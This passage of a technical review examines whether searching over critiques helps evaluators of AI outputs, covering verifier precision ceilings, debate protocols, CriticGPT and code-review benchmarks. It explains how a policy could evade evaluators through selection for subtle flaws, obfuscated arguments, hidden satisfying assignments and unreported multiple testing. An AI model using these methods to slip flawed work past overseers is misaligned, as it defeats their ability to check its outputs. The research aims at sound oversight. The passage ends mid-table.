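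Critics may share errors because they accept the proposer's framing, such as its rule or its way of dividing up the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that critics did this in 85–100% of the reviews that endorsed a wrong answer, checking the answer against that framing instead of the original problem. In 95–100% of the reviews that reached the right verdict, the critic worked through the problem again. Sampling more critiques would not help much if every sample starts from the same misreading.

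Material a critic has already read can also mislead it. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), a system for open mathematical problems, a critic that kept its history accepted versions of an incomplete proof in seven iterations, while a critic that started fresh rejected all of them. The critic rejected another proof at every stage, although human referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions.

In *Viva La Vida* (2026), a second model blocked errors that a single checker would have let through. A verifier based on Gemini approved three of twelve attempts at an open problem, one of them as "mathematically rigorous, complete", and a verifier based on GPT rejected all three. Because no verifier other than Gemini approved any attempt, the result doesn't show whether the GPT verifier would have accepted a correct proof.

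### Why choosing among many solutions reaches a ceiling

Much of the best evidence for the sceptical view comes from systems that sample many solutions and choose one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that keep writing programs until one passes a set of tests. They used the original tests of two Python benchmarks as the verifier and much larger test sets to decide whether a program was correct.

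Some wrong programs pass the original tests, and further sampling doesn't make those tests stricter. On any one task, the chance that an accepted program is correct is the same on the first attempt as on the hundredth. Even unlimited sampling therefore cannot raise accuracy above the share of accepted programs that are correct, averaged over the tasks. For several weaker models, this ceiling was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

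When some tasks are easy and others hard, later acceptances are less reliable than early ones. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model based on results for Llama 3.1 8B. The generator solves easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, 87% of the time and hard tasks 13% of the time. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, the system accepts a correct program with probability 56% and a wrong one with probability 11%. If the tests reject the first two attempts, the task is almost certainly hard. On the third attempt, the system then accepts a correct program with probability 15% and a wrong one with probability 21%.

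When wrong programs do harm, it is better to stop after fewer attempts. With the harm from a wrong program set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in one comparison, even if computation was free.

Iyengar turned the ceiling into an exact formula. Suppose a system generates N candidates, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the system picks at random from those it accepts. On a single task, if the candidates are independent,

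P(success) = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s is the probability that the verifier accepts it, whether or not it is correct. The second factor is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, which approaches 1 as N grows. The success rate therefore levels off at a/s, the verifier's precision on that task.

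Iyengar also asked whether more judging could raise the ceiling. The answer depends on whether additional judge calls increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. If they do, a majority vote lowers precision. Using published verdicts from eight AI judges, Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority of nine such calls:

| Effect of nine judge calls instead of one | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
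|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Rose from 50.7% to 53.4% | Fell by a quarter |
| Acceptance of correct answers | Rose from 93.1% to 95.5% | Rose by 7% |
| Change in final success | Between −0.3 and +0.1 points | Between +1.2 and +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so further votes tended to repeat the mistake. On GPQA, the judges' errors were scattered enough that voting removed some of them. The two results are evidence against any fixed rule about how many judges to use.

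Stroebl and colleagues found that the accepted programs of weaker models are more often wrong, since those models write many more wrong programs to begin with. Iyengar's result seems to point the other way because it covers only wrong programs. Those written by stronger models pass the tests more often, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on one benchmark. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a fixed check will catch the same share of a stronger policy's errors.

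The argument can also be made without measured error rates. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what it calls verifier-backed committee search, in which the system samples several possible next steps, critics remove some, and a model compares the rest in pairs to choose one. The paper proves that more sampling "cannot create an identification signal".

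The proof uses a simple case in which a generator picks at random from 100 possible steps, 99 of them good and one bad. The bad step turns up as often as any other, so the samples don't show which one it is. To identify it, a selector needs information from elsewhere, which it could get by running code, checking a proof, or consulting a reviewer that knows something relevant. By the same logic, if a critic is as likely to object to a sound step as to a flawed one, a thousand of its objections give no more information about whether a step is flawed than one does.

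### What carries over from solutions to critiques

Iyengar's formula applies directly if the evaluator ends up with only one critique. Suppose an answer is flawed, and 30% of the critic's comments identify the real flaw while the rest are spurious. With the validator from the earlier example, which passes 90% of true critiques and 10% of false ones, the chosen critique is true at most 79% of the time. If the flaw is harder to find and only 5% of the comments identify it, the chosen critique is true at most 32% of the time. The validator is therefore much less useful on subtle flaws, where a large search is most needed.

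This ceiling doesn't apply to an evaluator that examines every accepted critique, as the labelers in Saunders and colleagues' study did when they saw the whole list. But that evaluator has to judge all the critiques, and is then limited by its own errors.

The limits of voting apply only partly to evaluators. A system that solves problems must commit to one answer, and the right answer often has to be the most common one to win. A flawed answer may have several different flaws, and one true critique in fifty is enough to reject it if someone can confirm that critique. A vote among the critiques would discard it. Bay and Yearick's figures for voting are a reason for caution about evaluators that decide by majority vote, but they don't limit what an evaluator can achieve by checking critiques one at a time.

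Critics are worse off than solvers in one respect. A solvable problem has a correct solution to find, so Iyengar's success rate on any one problem never falls as N grows. But a sound answer has no true critique, so further checks of it can only add false alarms. Under the pessimistic rule with independent checks, precision eventually falls to the share of answers that are flawed. An evaluator therefore needs some way to decide when to stop searching, while a solver with a reliable verifier can keep trying until it succeeds.

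Critics also have an advantage, because validating a critique means confirming one claim, while verifying a solution means confirming all of it. Some wrong programs pass the tests used by Stroebl and colleagues because those tests cover only some inputs. A counterexample needs only one input to show that a program is wrong, provided that everyone agrees on the correct output.

### When validation is much easier than discovery

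The main reply to the sceptical view is that checking a critique is sometimes much easier than finding one. In those cases the validator's precision, which sets the limit on search, can be very high. Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from their argument because these programs never accept an invalid proof of a formal statement. Bay and Yearick likewise note that a perfect verifier would let a system use every correct solution it samples. In the worked example, if the validator passed no false critiques, precision would stay at 100% however many checks the evaluator ran, and only the flaws that the critic cannot find would limit the hit rate.

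A validator doesn't have to be perfect, but it does have to improve as the search grows. If it passes a share v of false critiques, the false-alarm rate after n independent checks is

1 − (1 − qv)^n ≈ nqv

when nqv is small. With q = 0.05, an evaluator that wants a false-alarm rate of about 5% can let v be about 1/n. It can tolerate a validator that passes one false critique in eight if it runs eight checks, but with a hundred checks the validator may pass only one in a hundred. Researchers have trained validators for this purpose, and their measured error rates determine how much search is worthwhile.

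The evaluator can also require critiques in a form that is easier to validate. Marro and colleagues' method requires checkable evidence for each objection. It also lets a critic object that the question is faulty, or that the answer leaves out steps and so can't be checked within a fixed budget. The last kind of objection makes the policy responsible for giving checkable answers, because a critic can challenge an obscure answer without first finding any error it may contain. It would also lead the evaluator to reject some answers that are correct but badly explained.

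Where no mechanical check exists, a weak signal may be enough. Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that if a model picks the better of two candidates more often than chance, a majority of repeated comparisons makes the choice more reliable. If it is right with probability ½ + σ and each vote is independent, the chance that r votes pick the wrong candidate is at most

e^(−2rσ²)

A model that is right 60% of the time has σ = 0.1, so 231 votes are enough to bring this bound below 1%. The votes must be independent, though, and that condition is hard to meet. The judges that accepted the same wrong MATH-500 answers violated it, and more votes on those answers would have added support for the wrong choice.

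In their largest experiment, however, the main obstacle was producing a correct fix, not recognizing one. They used GPT-5.4 nano on 500 software repair tasks and scored the results with hidden tests. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and eight attempts included at least one correct fix for 79.0%. Their selector, which never saw the hidden tests, reached 76.4%, or about 78% of the possible gain over a single attempt. In 89% of the tasks the system failed, none of the eight attempts was correct, so better selection could not have helped.

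Another experiment in the same paper used a fixed set of fixes sampled from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, and changed only what the selector could see. Giving the selector access to the code repository as well raised σ from 0.04 to 0.09 and raised the share of the possible gain it recovered from 24% to 40%. These selectors compared fixes and did not judge critiques, but an evaluator's validator may also benefit from more information about the answer. If the evaluator has already sampled some true critiques, giving the validator that information could be a better use of computation than sampling more critiques.

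## The case that the policy's own search has the advantage

A better validator helps an evaluator sort its own critiques, but it doesn't affect which answers the evaluator receives. The policy may have tried and discarded many answers before submitting one. People who expect the policy to keep the advantage give three reasons. First, choosing among attempts keeps the answers whose flaws the evaluator misses. Second, some flaws are much easier to create than to find. Third, the policy can learn things from its discarded attempts that the evaluator never sees.

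### What filtering leaves behind

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts at a hard problem, of which 100 are correct, 720 contain an obvious flaw and 180 contain a subtle one. The evaluator catches obvious flaws 95% of the time and subtle ones 10% of the time, and never flags a correct answer. The policy discards whatever the evaluator flags, and the evaluator then checks the rest again.

| Answers remaining | Correct | Obvious flaw | Subtle flaw | Share wrong | Hit rate of the next check |
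|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100 | 720 | 180 | 90% | 78% |
| After one filter | 100 | 36 | 162 | 66% | 25% |
| After two filters | 100 | 2 | 146 | 60% | 11% |

Filtering reduces the share of wrong answers from 90% to 60%. But the hit rate of 78% was measured on unfiltered attempts, so it is a poor guide to how well the evaluator will do on the filtered answers it receives. The table also assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching a flaw. If the evaluator always misses the same flaws, its hit rate after one filter is zero.

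Selection makes wrong answers more common only if the evaluator approves some kind of wrong answer more often than correct ones, which can happen because of false alarms. For example, if the evaluator wrongly flags 15% of correct answers, and so passes 85% of them, but passes 90% of subtly wrong ones, ten rounds of filtering raise the number of subtly wrong answers per correct one from 1.8 to 3.2. Training against the evaluator works similarly because it makes approved kinds of answer more likely, and researchers have measured the resulting overoptimization with reward models. A wider search for flaws can therefore backfire in training if it raises false alarms faster than it catches subtle errors.

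Selection concentrated errors in an early experiment. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, trained an image classifier to recognize a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time, and its errors were fairly scattered. Then two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The dishonest program could try all nine false digits and won if any of them worked. The honest program still won on 88.9% of images, so the classifier did much better with search on both sides than with random evidence.

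The remaining errors were mostly false claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the rules caused this. The programs could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so the honest program could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have ink. A longer search under the same rules might not have removed that weakness, but letting the programs reveal empty pixels could have.

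### Flaws that are cheap to create and costly to find

The logic puzzle 3-SAT shows how large the difference in computation can be. A policy can choose a secret value, true or false, for each of 300 variables. It then draws random clauses of three variables and discards any that the secret values make false, until 1,260 clauses remain. About one random clause in eight fails, so this takes roughly 1,440 draws. The policy then presents the list with the false claim that no assignment satisfies it.

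The secret assignment refutes the claim, and anyone can confirm this with at most 3,780 look-ups. But a critic that doesn't have it faces 2^300 possible assignments, or about 2 × 10^90, so even a trillion random guesses would be practically useless. Validation here is perfect and takes almost no compute, but it doesn't help a critic that has no counterexample to submit.

A good critic wouldn't guess at random. Programs that solve such puzzles rule out huge groups of assignments at once, and they need exponential time only on hard instances. The simple construction above also leaves a clue, because in the remaining clauses each variable appears in the form that its secret value makes true about four times in seven, instead of half the time. How hard a hidden assignment is to find therefore depends on how someone built the puzzle, and nobody has proved that any such puzzle must be hard. The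 example shows that a flaw can be easy to create and confirm while every known way of finding it is slow, but it doesn't show that flaws in ordinary programs or essays are like this.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

Whoever built the puzzle knows which assignment refutes the claim. Researchers studying debate between AI systems found a harder case, in which even the debater making an argument doesn't know where it fails.

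Irving and colleagues proposed a debate game in which two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Debate is a form of search in which an opponent decides where to look. Suppose an agent miscounts the primes in a range of about a trillion numbers. It must also state a count for each half, and either at least one of those counts is wrong or they don't add up to the total. The opponent points to a half with a wrong count, the agent splits that half again, and after about 40 rounds the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime.

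Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, such debates can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation. In the example, an opponent that cannot count the primes in each half has no basis for choosing between them.

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. Debaters who defended a wrong answer could often produce what *Debate update* calls an obfuscated argument. Both sides know that its conclusion is false, but only a few of its many steps are wrong, and neither side knows which. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

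They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its prime factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one is false could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular argument would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is far harder than checking the proof behind the test. They found the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long, including one with around 30 steps and less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about single steps to side with the honest debater. The team had not systematically tested whether other experts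 could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can rely on debaters of limited ability only if checking steps at random would expose a false argument. Whether random checks would expose it depends on how many steps must be wrong for the conclusion to fail. If one wrong step among 10,000 is enough, 100 random checks have a 1% chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when a quarter of the steps are wrong, 16 random checks will find a wrong one 99% of the time.

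The same difficulty could affect an evaluator that samples critiques without holding a debate, because more samples would only produce more guesses about where the flaw is.

### How much computation an honest critic needs

Later theorems give conditions under which an honest party with limited computation can still win. Each of them puts a demand on the answer.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a method in which the policy must write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The critic names one step that it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, an honest critic needs computation proportional to about T log T, even if the policy had unlimited computation to prepare a misleading argument. The number of human judgments does not depend on T.

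That result assumes people always give the same answer to the same question. For less certain judgments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. The policy states the probability that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If the critic objects, several people judge the study, and the policy loses if their answers differ too much from its estimate. The number of judgments grows with K², where K measures how much small changes in people's answers can change the final conclusion. The method saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T.

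This protocol would counter the hidden-assignment claim by shifting the work to the policy, which would have to prove step by step that no assignment satisfies the clauses. An honest critic could find a false step by checking each one. But nobody knows how to write a short proof for every list of clauses that has no solution, so the evaluator would also reject some true claims.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with arguments too long to write out. The policy, called the prover, splits its claim into a few subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge. The prover earns a reward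 only if it named the right direction. The reward is proportional to the estimator's error, as shown by later estimates and finally by the person's judgment.

Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. So the prover gains very little from a flawed argument if it can't find the flaw either.

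The theorem shows that for every dishonest prover there is an estimator that wins on average with comparable computation. "Comparable" is a loose term here, because the bound on the estimator's size includes the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. The proof's procedure for building the estimator also needs the correct answers at every step. Nobody would have these in practice, so developers would have to rely on training to find a good estimator.

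An honest prover, for its part, needs subclaims that it can answer and an argument that is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. If the conclusion requires all q subclaims to be true, one error is enough to overturn it, so ρ = q. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected this definition after an error in it undermined the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

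*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average-case guarantee with one that holds for every question. The critic either shows that the argument is too sensitive, in which case the policy loses, or picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters. If the answer is false, one debate with d levels of subclaims exposes it with probability at least ρ^(−d). With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 debates would expose a false answer 99% of the time. Checking every branch of those three levels would take 970,299 judgments if each claim rested on 99 papers.

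They also proved that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking questions. Suppose an argument splits each claim into ten subclaims, four levels deep, and all of them must hold. A checker that is right 90% of the time then needs at least 8,000 of the 10,000 possible human judgments, even if an honest assistant can read the entire argument. Clever search can therefore save few human judgments when every step must hold, unless a proof checker or other mechanical test can replace them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

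### What the evaluator cannot learn from the answer

The information argument applies even to flaws that would be easy to find if the evaluator had the right records. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent doing social science research, which should not calculate hundreds of subgroup statistics and then choose the most surprising one to analyze. If there are no real effects and the agent tests 200 subgroups at the usual 5% threshold, about ten will look significant by chance. Its report might present one of these with correct data, code and calculations.

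A critic that reads only this report can ask how many subgroups the agent tested, but it can't find the answer by sampling more critiques. The verdict depends on that number. A result with a 1% probability of arising by chance is fairly strong evidence if the agent ran only one test, but after 200 tests a standard correction would require a probability below 0.025%.

Discarded attempts can also show how uncertain an answer is. Suppose a policy tries a mathematics problem 100 times and gets 12 in 55 attempts and 14 in the other 45. It submits 12, and the evaluator sees one confidently worded solution. The evaluator can recover the missing information by sampling the policy another hundred times, so its only disadvantage is the extra compute. But more sampling would not show how many subgroups the research agent actually tested.

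The policy may not have information about its rejected attempts either. Often a separate program draws the samples, scores them and deletes all but one, and the policy has no record of the others. The developer who runs that program could save the rejected attempts and show them to the evaluator. This is harder when the policy has learned from its failures over many rounds of training, because what it learned is stored in its weights and not in a log.

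### Which replies answer which arguments

One reply is that ordinary mistakes are not planted. A programmer who forgets to handle an empty file hasn't tried to hide the error, and a critic may find it on the first attempt. This answers the cost argument well, because that argument's clearest example requires someone to hide a solution on purpose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that obfuscation arose naturally in the earlier debate experiments, but people in those experiments were deliberately defending wrong answers. The reply is much weaker against the selection argument. Nobody planted the subtle flaws in the table above, yet they made up nearly all the errors that survived filtering.

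Another reply, mainly to the information argument, is that the critic may share the policy's knowledge of where it cut corners. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same model for both debaters, because an agent much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. They also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it works. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute, since the critic must still convince a judge who cannot read activations. But a copy of the policy doesn't know a secret assignment that the policy drew at random in another session, or how many subgroups it tested there, unless the copy also receives the record of that session. Shared knowledge also doesn't help with an obfuscated argument, because the policy doesn't know where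 the flaw is either.

The most direct reply to the argument about the effort of checking is that the evaluator can demand answers in a form that is easy to check. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a prover that must supply enough reliable tests to make its code credible even if the estimator doubts any single test. This demand can also reduce the information problem if answers must include a complete list of the analyses the policy ran, and if the system produces that list automatically and the policy cannot leave anything out. A policy can still select for errors that pass the tests, so the demand prevents such selection only where no wrong answer can pass the check, as with formal proofs.

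Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in a conclusion without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from long experience with similar cases. A model trained on a large amount of data may be in the same position, and an evaluator that accepts only checkable arguments could not use that knowledge.

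## Searching over critiques of code: CriticGPT

All three views depend on how many real flaws a wider search adds for each spurious one. McAleese and colleagues measured this trade-off on code that ChatGPT wrote for ordinary requests. They trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, on human ratings of critiques and then added a search over the critiques it writes. The results therefore combine the effects of training and search, but some of the best-known figures come from the trained critic without search.

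### Planting bugs to train the critic

A critic can only learn from ratings if the raters can tell good critiques from bad ones. The researchers expected this to be difficult with ordinary answers, because many have no serious flaw and raters may struggle to check an obscure claim or notice what a critique left out. So they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code, a step they call tampering. The contractors then described each bug as if they had found it during a code review, which gave later raters a known flaw to look for.

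The bugs also had to be hard to find. Contractors had access to an existing critic, and their instructions were to confirm that it missed each bug in at least one of three samples. This is a mild filter. If the critic catches a bug with probability p on each independent attempt, the bug qualifies with probability

1 − p³

A bug that the critic catches half the time has an 88% chance of qualifying, and one that it catches 90% of the time still has a 27% chance. The researchers did not enforce the rule strictly, but they report that this method made the bugs noticeably subtler. They updated the contractors' critic twice, so some bugs were chosen to get past ChatGPT and others to get past an early CriticGPT.

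The contractor who had inserted a bug then compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one taken from the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique on several questions, including whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem. Finally, the contractor rated how good each critique was compared with the others. The researchers trained a reward model on these overall rankings and then used it to train the critic by reinforcement learning.

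Tampering seems to have been essential. Critics trained only on critiques of unaltered code did much worse on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs, as rated by GPT-4. Raters agreed less often when they had no known bug to refer to, which the researchers suspect produced a worse reward model.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

The search that CriticGPT uses is called Force Sampling Beam Search. A beam search extends several drafts in parallel and keeps only the best ones after each round. "Force" refers to the constrained decoding described earlier. The search works as follows:

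1. Start an empty critique with the mark that opens a quotation, and sample four continuations. Each one has to quote part of the code and comment on it.
2. Score the four drafts with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the signal that ended each draft, along with any closing paragraph that contains no quotation. Add the opening mark again and sample four continuations of each draft.
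4. Keep the best two of these eight drafts and repeat, for four rounds in total.
5. Choose the final critique from the drafts of all four rounds.

The first round extends one empty draft and produces four candidates. Each of the other three rounds extends two drafts and produces eight. With n continuations per draft, k drafts kept and d rounds, the total is

n × (k × (d − 1) + 1) = 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28

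Short critiques from the first round stay in the running, so the search doesn't have to end with a long one. The final choice is the candidate with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights

where a highlight is a quoted passage with its comment. The following made-up scores show how the modifier changes the winner:

| Candidate | Highlights | Reward-model score | Total with modifier 0 | Total with modifier 0.3 | Total with modifier 0.8 |
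|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| B | 4 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| C | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 6.3 |

The modifier is the largest drop in reward-model score that one more highlight can offset. A wins with a modifier of 0, B with 0.3 and C with 0.8. B has two more highlights than A and its reward-model score is 0.4 lower, so it beats A once the modifier exceeds 0.2.

The search gives a highlight the same bonus whether its comment is true or false. Only the reward model's score can count against a spurious flaw, so the quality of the search is limited by how well the reward model recognizes spurious flaws.

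McAleese and colleagues tested four modifiers, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlights. Unless they state otherwise, "CriticGPT" means the trained critic with search and an average of four highlights.

### What CriticGPT caught

The researchers used two sets of flawed programs. One contained inserted bugs held out from training. The other contained naturally occurring errors from ChatGPT answers, where a rater had given a low score and pointed out a clear problem. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to find. The natural errors were more realistic but probably easier to find than average, because a person had already caught each one.

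For comparison, contractors wrote their own critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, and could run code and consult reference manuals. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

On naturally occurring errors, the raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the contractor's in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's also in 63%. On inserted bugs, they preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and both models caught many more bugs than the contractors did. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. They think some people could surely beat the models, but they consider these contractors representative of those who supply OpenAI's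 training data.

The researchers trained critics of several sizes and measured how often each missed an inserted bug. They extrapolated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to match the critic trained with reinforcement learning, though they call this estimate naive. It also doesn't measure the effect of search, since this version of the critic didn't use any. The test bugs came from the same tampering process as most of the critic's training data.

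The critic also found problems outside code. The researchers took ChatGPT training examples that a rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code, and sampled one critique of each. When a critique claimed a problem, a contractor read it and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

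The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, whereas the 6% comes from a second look that did not depend on a critic's objection. If the critic had flagged half of the answers, the problems found would amount to 12% of all answers. A contractor who has just read an objection may also be more likely to accept it. Even so, critiques with high reward-model scores were more likely to reveal a problem and less likely to contain a hallucinated one, which suggests that the reward model could partly distinguish true critiques from false ones.

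The study also complicates the earlier finding by Saunders and colleagues that models detect flaws in summaries that they don't put into words. For code, a classifier's score was a poor guide to what a critic could find. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

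### What longer critiques cost

Throughout the project, critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a bug. Models that hallucinated more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. To show this trade-off for naturally occurring errors, the researchers plotted the rate of comprehensive critiques (those that missed no clear and severe problem) against the rate of spurious claims.

Reinforcement learning alone made the critic precise but could leave it less comprehensive than ChatGPT. The researchers say this was because the trained critic had become more conservative and had received less training compute than the production version of ChatGPT. They also found that it had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. The critic had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training.

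Search made up for much of this caution. As the researchers raised the length modifier, the critiques selected from the trained critic became more comprehensive but also contained more spurious claims. CriticGPT with search was still more comprehensive than ChatGPT and had substantially fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, which is good evidence that training and search together can make critiques more comprehensive while reducing spurious claims.

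The quality of the critic mattered as well as that of the scorer. When the researchers ran the same search with ChatGPT as the critic, its critiques became more comprehensive but never reached high precision. Because raters judged whole critiques, the curve does not show how many more real flaws the search found for each spurious one it added.

#### Adding a person to the search

In another condition, contractors wrote their reviews with CriticGPT's critique already filled in. They often kept or deleted the model's comments, and less often edited them or added their own. The resulting critiques were substantially more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. They were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own but had fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs.

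This combination lay beyond the model-only curve, so no length modifier gave the model alone as good a balance. The contractors helped mostly by removing spurious comments, which supports the claim that people can recognize some false critiques more easily than they can find real flaws. They didn't remove all of them, and contractors who worked without the model made the fewest spurious claims.

The better balance did not lead raters to prefer the teams' critiques more often overall. Raters preferred the critiques of human-critic teams to those of unaided contractors in 60% of comparisons. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' slightly more often, but the difference is within the margin of error. Having fewer false claims may matter more in a training pipeline that needs accurate labels than it did to these raters.

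### Limits of the CriticGPT results

The test programs were short. Answers in the training data averaged under 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the critic never had to look through several files. Real bugs can also be spread over many lines and be hard to explain in a comment on one passage. The contractors inserted most of the training bugs on purpose, so the mix differs from the errors that models make naturally. Although CriticGPT reduced hallucinated bugs, the researchers say the absolute rate of hallucinated bugs remained quite high.

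The search could also select spurious flaws that the reward model scores too highly. The same kind of reward model was used to train the critic, so training can reinforce these false claims before the search selects them. This is a form of reward-model overoptimization. All the reported searches used 28 candidates, so they don't show whether a much larger search would find more real flaws or only more false ones with high scores.

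The competition-programming experiment described earlier doesn't settle this either. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct and could not run code. They saw only one sampled critique of each program, from an early critic that did not use Force Sampling Beam Search.

McAleese and colleagues also assumed that catching more flaws leads to better training labels and a better policy. They noted that critics may introduce consistent biases, which could make training worse. An ideal experiment would collect separate training data at each point on the curve and compare the resulting policies, but they considered this too expensive.

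### Expert annotations as ground truth

Researchers need answers with known flaws to measure whether search finds real ones. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025; published at AAAI 2026) provides five such datasets, covering medicine, mathematics and science, programming, law and surgery, and the constructed language Lojban. Experts identified or checked the errors in long answers, so researchers can test whether a model named the right flaw as well as whether it rejected the answer.

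For the programming set, they used GPT-4 to insert a subtle bug into correct solutions and confirmed with tests that the altered programs failed. They kept 325 bugs that GPT-4 missed in a separate attempt, and added 325 correct solutions to other problems. Two programmers examined each program. The researchers removed two problems, leaving 648. GPT-4 also supplied arguments for and against each program, and the programmers looked for faults in both.

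The human results suggest that judging a program can be much easier than judging an argument about it:

| Task for human experts | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a program is correct | 98.4% accuracy |
| Decide whether an argument reaches the right verdict on a program | 92.2% accuracy |
| Name the fault in an argument with the wrong verdict | 59.6% match with the reference |
| Name the fault in an argument with the right verdict but faulty reasoning | 26.4% match with the reference |

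Annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the right verdict. A person who already believes that a program is broken may therefore accept a critique that blames the wrong line. But the low match rate may be partly due to ambiguity, because an argument can have several faults and experts may describe different ones. A Claude model decided whether two descriptions matched, which could also add errors.

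Models also differed more in their ability to identify a flaw than to detect that one existed. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at identifying the error.

In the sets on law, surgery and Lojban, experts labeled individual sentences as correct, flawed or ambiguous. Researchers can therefore measure how often a critic wrongly flags correct sentences. Most critique studies lack such a false-alarm rate for individual claims. Recchia and colleagues tested models' judgments without a search over critiques, so their results can serve as a baseline for search but don't measure its effect. Many of the errors in the datasets are also artificial, a weakness shared by the inserted bugs used for CriticGPT.

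### Later tests of search over code reviews

*SWR-Bench* (2025) measured the effect of repeated sampling more directly. It uses 1,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project). In half of them, human reviewers had asked for substantive changes, an average of 1.9 per pull request. The other half had no known defects beyond trivial ones. A reviewing model gets credit for each issue it raises that matches one from the human reviewers, and any other issue counts as a false positive.

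Reviews by the same model varied a great deal, and only 27 of the known issues turned up in all five runs. Reviews also found a smaller share of the issues when a pull request had more of them. One of the best tools found 38% of the issues in pull requests with a single known issue, but only 9% in those with five or more. Both results suggest that a second or third review should help.

The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten independent reviews of each pull request and then merge them into one. Recall rose from 13.9% to 30.4%, and F1 rose from 15.3% to 21.9%. Precision, calculated from these figures, stayed at about 17%.

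| Approximate totals over 1,000 pull requests | One review | Ten reviews, merged |
|---|---|---|
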